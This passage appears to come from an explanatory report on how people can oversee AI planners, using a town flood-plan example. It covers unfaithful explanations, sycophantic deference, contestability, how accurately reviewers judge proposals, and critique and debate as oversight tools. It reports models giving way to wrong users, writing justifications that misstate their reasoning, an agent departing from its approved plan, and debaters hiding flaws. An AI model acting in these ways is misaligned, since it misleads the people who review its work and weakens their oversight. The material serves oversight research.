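Explanations significantly improved people's judgement, but the comparison was badly unbalanced. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was correct. In one, they wrote that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. People who saw explanations decided after reading them, whereas people judging the plain language model decided before they learned the outcome. Surprisingly, people who had effectively been given the answer still got 12% of the plans wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations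 written by the model would help.

Revision seemed to make people trust the planner more and judge it less accurately, though neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself when it had the chance. Participants could only choose where the rewrite began, so they couldn't tell the model what was wrong. A resident who could state her objection might do better, if the model handled it properly.

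### Explanations that don't reflect how the plan was made

A language model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it produced the plan. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that explanations can misstate what drove a model's answer. Convincing explanations also warrant caution because, according to Chen and colleagues, developers often train language models on human ratings, which can favour appealing answers over correct ones. Neither paper measured how often explanations of plans are unfaithful.

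The town could test for this much as it would measure uptake. Suppose the planner's stated reason for choosing the embankment is the gravel. The town could change "gravel" to "solid clay" in the planner's instructions and run it 20 times with each version. If the embankment appears in 18 out of 20 plans either way, the gravel probably wasn't the deciding reason.

The result could still mislead if the planner had two reasons that were each enough to reject the wall. If it rejected the wall because of the gravel and also because a wall would block the view of the river, removing the gravel alone would not change the decision. The town would have to remove each reason separately and then both together.

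The resident can avoid some of this difficulty by asking for an alternative plan as well as a justification. An engineer can check the cost and flood risk of a wetland plan without knowing why the language model preferred the embankment. The alternative has to be a complete plan, because the model could easily write that a wetland would be too expensive without working out a plan for one.

### Giving way to any objection

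A planner can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting whatever the resident says. Researchers call this sycophancy, and *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that language models often defer to users who challenge an answer.

Yang and colleagues tested when this happens, using eight language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each model answered a question, and then a scripted user pushed a different answer three times. On questions with a known answer, the user was always wrong. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing the user's answer, excluding those where it agreed from the start.

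| Type of question | Share ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where the model must combine 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, models gave in to the user in only 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, but in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. So when models gave in, it was usually because they couldn't solve the puzzle and followed a user who sounded sure.

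Yang and colleagues then ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning. On the harder puzzles, the share of conversations in which the model gave way fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. This is strong evidence that reasoning helps when a model can check the claim itself, although it comes from only two models. Reasoning helped less when there was nothing to check, and GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of personal choices.

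The resident's challenge combines both kinds of question. A good model might work out from the survey data whether a wall would leak, but there is no correct answer to whether the town should save her street. A planner that agrees with her about the street may agree just as readily with the next person, who wants the cheaper embankment, and the plan would then depend on who spoke last.

The wording of a challenge matters less than people might expect. Plain repetition won agreement in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more than emotional appeals or fallacies such as false claims of authority. A detailed argument may have more effect. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong answer and a justification to each question, and every model tested did worse. Some of the strongest models were highly vulnerable to justifications taken from another model's mistaken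 attempt at the same exercise.

In Yang and colleagues' factual questions and puzzles, the user was always wrong, so a planner that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. The resident needs a planner that also changes its answer when she is right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts changes in both directions, calling a change from right to wrong "regressive" and one from wrong to right "progressive".

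Studies disagree about whether challenging a model more often leads it to correct a wrong answer or abandon a correct one. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges that offered no alternative answer made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models with room to finish reasoning corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned correct ones. When replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, suppressing one kind of change also suppressed the other. Differences in how much the models could reason may explain part of the disagreement.

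Whether challenges help on balance also depends on how often the planner's first answer is right. If 80% of first answers are right, and challenges fix 30% of the wrong ones but overturn 10% of the right ones, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If challenges overturn only 5% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 2 points.

The town could test its planner with valid and invalid objections written in the same style. It wants a planner that changes its plan much more often after valid objections than after invalid ones. If the planner changes its plan after nine out of ten valid objections and eight out of ten invalid ones, it is mostly giving in to whoever objects. If it changes its plan after only one in ten of each, it is ignoring people.

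The resident can also make the model less likely to give way to her. Yang and colleagues recommend asking a model to compare options without saying which one the user prefers. She might ask for the costs and risks of the embankment and the wetland, and save her opinion about the street for the council.

### Who decides whether the challenge succeeds?

Even a planner that responds well to objections shouldn't have the final say on whether they are valid. Research on contestable AI studies how people can dispute a system's decisions and get them changed. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) sets out four requirements: the system must explain its decisions, people must have grounds for contesting them, the two sides must be able to interact, and the system must be able to fix any problems a successful challenge reveals. EU data protection law includes a right to contest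 certain automated decisions.

The resident first needs the planner's reasons, to have something specific to dispute. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed public submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework. The submissions called for a process that notifies people of a decision and explains it in a way that gives them grounds to contest it. For the flood plan, that would mean publishing the survey data, the value the planner puts on each home, and its reasons for choosing the embankment.

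Someone other than the planner then has to judge the objection. If the same language model judges it, the model may defend the plan with an explanation that doesn't reflect how it made the plan, or it may just give in. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) points out that people can usually get the reasoning behind a human decision through internal or external reviews. The town could appoint an engineer who had no part in commissioning or running the planner. Other AI systems might help her by arguing for and against the plan, but she should be able to order a new survey when the facts are in dispute.

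This reviewer needs the power to change the result. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* suggests letting users override a system's decisions. The reviewer could make "keep the street" a binding constraint, correct the planner's data or ask the council to decide what a home is worth. If she can only forward comments to the planner, the planner still decides what happens to the street.

*Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites an argument that putting a human in the loop isn't enough unless the people affected can have a real exchange with those in control. It also describes a design framework for contestable AI, but notes that nobody had yet validated it. *Fair and Responsible AI* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2021) argues that the design of a contestation process affects how fair people think it is and how satisfied they are. A council could therefore improve its satisfaction scores without changing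 any plans, so it should also record how many challenges succeeded and what changed as a result.

Demolition and other work on the street have to wait until the reviewer replies, so the process needs a fixed period for objections and a fixed date for the reply to limit the delay. If the undefended town has a 5% chance of flooding each year and a flood would cause £50 million of damage, putting off the embankment for a year adds about £2.1 million in expected damage.

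Most of the Australian submissions treated contesting a decision as appealing it afterwards. That can work for a refused loan, which a bank can still grant later, but the resident and the people in the village downstream have to be able to challenge the plan while it is still a proposal. The villagers may not know that the town is planning anything unless the council tells them.

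## How well do people judge a machine's proposal before it is carried out?

The villagers downstream are safe only if somebody notices, before the flood plan is carried out, that it would send water their way. Reviewing such a plan takes three abilities. The reviewer has to spot broken rules, such as a cost above the council's budget. She has to predict whether the plan will work, which here means keeping the town dry. She also has to foresee side effects that no rule forbids and that may not affect the town, such as a flooded village. These abilities don't always go together. For example, a planning officer who knows every regulation may not know whether an embankment would leak.

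Most of the evidence comes from studies of research ideas, and most of it concerns how well people predict whether an idea will work. Research ideas are easier to study than plans such as a town's flood defences, because someone can carry out an idea within a few months and compare the result with what reviewers expected. A town builds one flood defence and never sees how the alternatives would have done, so it rarely finds out whether its reviewers were right.

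### Rating ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one research idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, produced ideas on the same topics. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model. The team had a language model rewrite every idea in the same format and tone so that reviewers would not recognise the machine's style.

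Then 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing their source and scored them from 1 to 10. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation. The gap remained statistically significant whether the team counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

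The writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the ten days they had for the task, and on average the writers placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. But the scores matter more here as evidence about the reviewers than as a comparison between people and AI.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10). A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no correlation. Reviewers could therefore like an idea a lot while doubting that anyone could carry it out.

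They also disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups would put the idea on the same side of the line between the best and worst. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers about language models at ICLR 2024, a major AI conference, agreed 71.9% of the time. A scientist may also disagree with her own earlier rating. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a two-wave study that challenges treating scientists' evaluations as a fixed standard.

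### Carrying the ideas out

A year later, the same team tested the ratings against results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea to carry out, chosen at random within the researcher's preferred topics. Nineteen got an idea from a person and 24 got one from the AI. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their experiments in short papers. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whether a person or the AI had proposed each idea.

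| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Harsher reviewers can't explain this, because they would have marked down the human ideas too, and those scores hardly changed on three of the four measures. The human ideas then scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it remains unclear whose ideas were better. Still, the reviewers had clearly overrated the AI's ideas before execution, by nearly two points out of ten for effectiveness.

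Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had beaten existing ones. They also noticed problems that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

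Some of the AI's ideas called for work that people were unlikely to do. One proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had called a potentially major contribution. The person who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money. People made the same substitution when carrying out five other AI ideas, but none of the human ones. Leaving out all six didn't change the main result. Another AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist.

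The first ratings also said very little about which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. These figures are rough. With 24 AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.3. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes the observed correlation towards zero:

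observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the ideas themselves rather than from who reviewed them. If it were 0.4 in both rounds, even a perfect relation between promise and performance would produce a measured correlation of only 0.4. So the experts may have had more insight than the figures suggest, because noise in the scores would hide some of it. But this doesn't much help anyone who has to act on the ratings, because the noise affects their decisions too.

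A correlation can be converted into the two rates that matter for review, the catch rate and the false refusal rate. Suppose the worst tenth of ideas are unacceptable, the reviewer refuses the tenth she rates lowest, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.16, she would refuse about 16% of the unacceptable ideas and about 9% of the acceptable ones. Refusing ideas at random would give 10% for both. Even a correlation of 0.5 would raise her catch rate only to about 32%.

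### Picking the better of two ideas

Scoring a single idea out of ten may be needlessly hard, since reviewers differ on what a six means. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The correct choice was the idea that had done better on most of the benchmarks in a published paper.

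Twenty-five NLP experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts on each pair, and spent about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The experts with the best record on each topic together scored 60%, but that figure is inflated because the team selected them using their answers to the same questions.

Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts therefore had little shared expertise for a majority vote to draw on, and some of what they did share was misleading. They often chose the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had performed worse.

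OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did better after the team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%, and 77% of a full test set of 1,585. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time scored close to 50%. To be marked right, the models had to give the same answer whichever idea came first. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, the fine-tuned system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

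Training on records of what worked seems to have helped more than general ability did. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned models can match or beat stronger models at predicting which research ideas will succeed, but it doesn't measure how much they would help someone choose which ideas to pursue.

The human result has limits too. With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The selected pairs were also difficult, since the trained system did worse on them than on the full test set. And every idea had been good enough for somebody to test and report in a paper. Hopeless ideas rarely get that far, so the experiment doesn't measure how well experts would reject them. The experts' task resembles a town's choice between two competent flood plans. If the town's planner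 sometimes produces nonsense, someone also needs to recognise it, which may be much easier.

### Judging finished work

Experts can be much more confident when they have results in front of them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, another major AI conference, but were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

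The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They complained of poorly motivated experiments, dense writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. In one paper, the agent had tried a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could be useful.

Yet both sets of authors noticed that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. If they had reviewed only those hypotheses, they might well have approved them. The agents went wrong later, when they tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small datasets they had built by hand or generated artificially. The agents abandoned these hypotheses within ten hours and built their papers around negative results.

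One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan, because the plan was sensible and the agent didn't follow it. Approving a proposal limits the planner only if the proposal describes what will happen, however good the reviewer's judgement is.

The team also asked 12 collaborators for predictions before the runs. The median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. The forecasters knew how the agents would work but not which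 questions they would get, and two papers are too few to tell whether 30% was a good estimate. Still, a reviewer who expected the engineering to fail would have put safeguards in the wrong place.

The original authors knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and saw nearly all the same failures. Bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, though two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

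### Spotting a broken rule

Checking a proposal against a rule ought to be easier than predicting its results. Research has a clear rule against plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested AI-written research documents for violations.

Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to assume that the documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals generated with the system from the 2024 study, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant every part of the method matched one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant the AI had assembled much of it from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the earlier papers and asked whether they agreed.

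The original authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases where the original authors couldn't be reached, the figure was 36%. Two of the four examples from the 2024 study were among the confirmed cases. One of those two matched a 2023 paper step by step but used different names, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

The 2024 reviewers had missed this one, even though 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to argue that an idea wasn't new. They were scoring each idea on several qualities, and nobody had told them to suspect copying. The experts in the later study were checking only for copying and had reason to suspect it.

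Experts who are looking for copying can also overstate it. The published scores imply that the researchers whose work was allegedly copied ruled on 18 accusations and upheld 12, so about a third went too far. Gupta and Pruthi warn that their instructions may have biased the experts toward finding copying. The experiment also can't show what share of the copied ideas the experts caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. Nor can it show whether AI copies more than researchers do, because it included no documents written by people.

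Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 published papers, then tested whether language models could detect the copying. The models recognised about 89% of the copies when given the disguised idea and its source side by side, but only 51% to 69% when they had to find the source with a search tool.

The town's rules differ in the same way. Anyone can check "demolish no homes" by counting the homes in the plan. A ban on building over the nesting sites of a rare bird is just as clear, but the reviewer has to know that the birds nest in the meadow where the planner has put the wetland. If the plan doesn't mention the birds, she can't tell from it that the wetland breaks the rule.

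### When the proposal comes with an argument

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied people who had to apply checkable criteria and make judgements of taste in the same sitting. In their experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for socially useful ventures, 228 screeners decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should go through to the next round.

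Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who worked alone. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when the advice rested on objective criteria, meaning facts that a screener could check. On subjective criteria, where screeners had less to check the advice against, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale.

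The 72 screeners classed as experts responded to the AI in much the same way as the others. These experts were people connected with MIT Solve, such as staff, sponsors or regular reviewers, so specialists in medicine might have been harder to sway.

More encouragingly, when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who made more mouse clicks were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen a rationale. It is unclear from the clicks whether looking closely made them doubt the AI or whether they already disagreed and were looking for evidence.

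Following the AI more often isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a revised account of the experiment, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that screeners with AI help did better than those without it. Screeners followed recommendations more often when they came with rationales, but did no better than with bare recommendations. The researchers also found signs that the rationales led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. This is worrying for human influence, because an input channel is supposed to let in unusual ideas like the engineer's wetland.

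In this experiment the AI gave advice about other people's proposals, whereas an AI planner writes the proposal itself and can supply a fluent argument for every part of it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains that organisations have long treated a good pitch as a sign of ability because writing one took knowledge and effort. Generative AI makes such pitches easy to produce, so they are now weaker evidence of ability. For example, a council that receives a flood plan with 40 pages of confident detail can no longer infer that somebody spent weeks studying the river.

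### Foreseeing side effects

None of these studies tested whether reviewers could foresee harm to people outside the project. The review forms asked about qualities such as novelty and effectiveness, and a prompting method that fails mostly wastes the time of the people who tried it. The nearest thing to evidence is that reviewers in Si and colleagues' study rarely noticed before execution that a method would use a lot of computing power. That problem affects the project itself, so it is probably easier to think of than harm to outsiders, such as a flood in another village.

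There is reason to expect side effects to be the hardest part of review. A reviewer checking rules has a list to work through, and one predicting success at least knows which outcome to think about. For a side effect, someone has to come up with the possibility before anyone can assess it:

catch rate = chance that the reviewer thinks of the effect × chance that she then judges it correctly

Suppose an engineer has a 50% chance of thinking about the village and, if she does, a 90% chance of judging the danger correctly. Her chance of catching the problem is then 45%. Better hydrology can raise that to 50% at most, but asking other people can raise it much further. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of thinking about the village, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of them will, and the chance of catching the problem rises to about 79%.

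The reviewers' chances of catching a problem won't be independent if they all come from the same office and have the same blind spots. A villager would add more than a third engineer, since she is unlikely to overlook the village. The three reviewers also shouldn't decide by majority vote, as the experts on research ideas did, because if only one of them has thought of the village, she will be outvoted two to one.

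It makes more sense to let any single reviewer trigger a closer check, although this produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of acceptable plans, at least one of three independent reviewers will object to about 27% of them. The town can tolerate this if an objection leads to an afternoon spent checking the plan against a flood map, but not if it causes the plan to be rejected.

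Researchers could measure this ability much as they use planted errors to measure a catch rate. They could write realistic plans with known side effects that no rule mentions, give the plans to reviewers with different backgrounds, and count how many effects each reviewer names without a prompt. A second group could get a list of possible effects to consider. Comparing the groups would show how much of the problem is failing to think of an effect rather than misjudging it.

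### From research ideas to flood plans

People probably judge proposals for familiar kinds of work better than the findings about research ideas suggest. Researchers choose ideas because nobody knows whether they will work. Embankments are old technology, and an engineer can calculate how much water one will hold back. She can also spend weeks assessing a proposal, whereas the experts choosing between two research ideas took nine minutes. But more time alone may not be enough. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent half an hour on each idea, and their ratings were still nearly useless as forecasts.

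The comparison is closer when a planner proposes a new kind of plan, such as an untried type of barrier or a scheme to change where people choose to live. Reviewers then have few past cases to judge by and must rely on whether the proposal sounds right, much as the reviewers of prompting ideas did.

In one respect, plans with wider consequences are harder to judge than research, because people see fewer outcomes to learn from. An NLP researcher can learn from dozens of experiments, yet the experts still struggled. A councillor may approve only one flood defence in her career. If it is meant to withstand a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year, there is a 74% chance that no such flood will come within 30 years. Until one comes, a useless embankment would look as good as a sound one.

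Mistakes also do more harm to the town than to a research funder. A funder can lose money on eight of ten ideas and still be delighted because the other two succeed, so even slightly better predictions are useful to it. The town can't make up for one disastrous plan with a few very good ones.

The planners have also changed since these experiments, which used research ideas from 2024 models. Current models probably make fewer crude mistakes, such as relying on a dataset that doesn't exist. If so, reviewers will see fewer bad proposals, but those that remain may be harder to recognise, especially if training on human approval has made errors less noticeable. Tired reviewers will miss more of them. Reviewers today may catch a larger or smaller share of bad proposals than these studies suggest, so a town that needs to know would have to test its own reviewers.

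The council can also ask less of reviewers by having part of a plan carried out before they approve the rest. Reviewers of the finished research papers saw problems that reviewers of the ideas had missed. The council could pay for drilling along the riverbank, or build a tenth of the wetland and measure how much water it holds after heavy rain. Each stage would need its own approval, since an agent that gets permission for 42 hours of exploration may stop after five. Staging works less well for the embankment, because building half of it doesn't provide half the protection, and the town can't undo the demolition of the street.

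## Can other AI systems help people judge?

Before voting, the council could ask a second AI model to examine the flood plan. Researchers have mostly studied two ways to do this. In critique, the second model lists a proposal's faults and a person checks the list. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which side is right. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

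### Listing the faults

A critic model reads the proposal and lists specific faults, ideally linking each to the relevant passage. The reviewer checks each fault, then rejects the plan, sends it back or dismisses the fault.

An AI critic could help because a fault may be easier to confirm than to find, although researchers dispute how far that holds for plans. An engineer who reads that the embankment would push water towards the village can check the claim against a flood map, even if she would not have thought of the village herself. In the earlier example, she caught the danger only 45% of the time, because she thought of the village in half of cases and judged the danger correctly in 90% of those. Suppose a critic mentions the village in 80% of its reviews, independently of whether she thinks of it. She then considers the village in 90% of cases, and if she still judges the danger correctly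 in 90% of those, her catch rate rises to 81%.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether criticisms written by a model help people find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some participants saw eight of these criticisms with each summary, which they could use, edit or ignore. They found about 50% more faults than those without them and took little extra time.

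To check whether reviewers had simply accepted bad criticisms, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate fault that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the fault 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both groups (73% without help and 71% with it). Help therefore improved detection, but reviewers who had it still missed more than half of the deliberate faults.

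Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed without being able to name the flaw. This gap didn't clearly close in larger models. An empty list of faults is therefore weak evidence that a plan is sound. The council could also ask the critic how likely the plan is to contain a serious fault, and examine the plan more closely if the critic gives a high probability but identifies no fault.

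Two years later, OpenAI tried critique on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. A critic model, CriticGPT, caught many more of these bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. The researchers expected that some people could beat the model, but OpenAI was using reviewers like these.

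CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, people who saw the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

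CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Its longer lists included more real bugs but also more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list caught about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own.

McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines. The danger to the village might be spread out in the same way, if finding it requires combining the height of the embankment in one chapter with the shape of the valley in another.

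### Arguing both sides

In a debate over the flood plan, one model would argue that the village will stay dry and another that it will flood. In each round, both models read the earlier rounds and write an argument. A judge then reads the transcript and chooses a side.

Debate rests on the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. A debater defending a false claim has to make it fit everything the opponent might bring up. The opponent can also narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disagreement about a large software change that comes down to which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. The flood debate might likewise come down to the height of one riverbank.

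Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer that is right half the time, and the judge can question the consultant. A planner that defends its own plan is in much the same position.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The AI debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, where a single AI argued for one answer, and 60% with no help. The researchers selected the 21 judges from 30 candidates, based partly on how well they explained their decisions.

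Letting the judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. When judges in debates got the answer wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotes. In separate tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones because they had no opponent to correct them when they misled the judge.

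The verified quotes were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise make up a different story in which its answer was correct. For the flood plan, the equivalent would be survey data that both debaters can cite but neither can alter. The judges in the study lacked only information, whereas a council may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the hydrology.

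### Claims people already have opinions about

A resident who has watched the river for 40 years already has firm opinions before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants ran on GPT-4o and could cite scientific sources.

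Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap came from consultancy making them less accurate. They gave up a correct answer in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics improved with both, and the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

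We can convert the consultancy results into catch rates and false refusal rates if we treat the consultant's answer as the plan, a right answer as an acceptable plan, and a judge's decision against the consultant as a refusal. Rahman and colleagues report the results separately for right and wrong consultants, which gives the first two rows below. For the third row, we assume that judges in debates are equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable plans. The last column applies the rates to a set of plans of which 2% are unacceptable.

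| Help for the judge | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Unacceptable share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 61% | 38% | 1.3% |
| One model arguing for the plan | 37% | 16% | 1.5% |
| Two models debating the plan | 70% | 30% | 0.9% |

Hearing from a plan's advocate made judges much more willing to approve both good and bad plans. On balance, the plans they approved were slightly worse than if they had heard nothing. Debate did better, but it led judges to refuse 30% of good plans, which a council would be unlikely to accept. These results are only a rough guide, because half of the advocates in the experiment were wrong, and people who expect nearly every plan to be sound may judge differently.

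*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people. Each person took part in one session about a little-known scientific or technological development. The debaters and consultants ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but changed little after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

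The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, their score would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the gain. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 judges, and that many people guessing would score 57.6% or better about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

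Combining votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight produced the highest final score, 65.3%. Group discussion of the debate added nothing. Voting suits this task because the debate shows every judge both possibilities, which isn't the case when only one reviewer has thought of a side effect.

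Debate doesn't always help. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in 2022 did not improve people's answers to reading questions. They also cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

Truth may also not have much of an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener wasn't confident. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only with people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also gave AI systems a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders. Participants talked with a single AI, with no opponent to expose falsehoods, but the results suggest that a judge who is new to a subject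 will depend heavily on how well an opponent can do so.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater can sometimes win with a false claim by making an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

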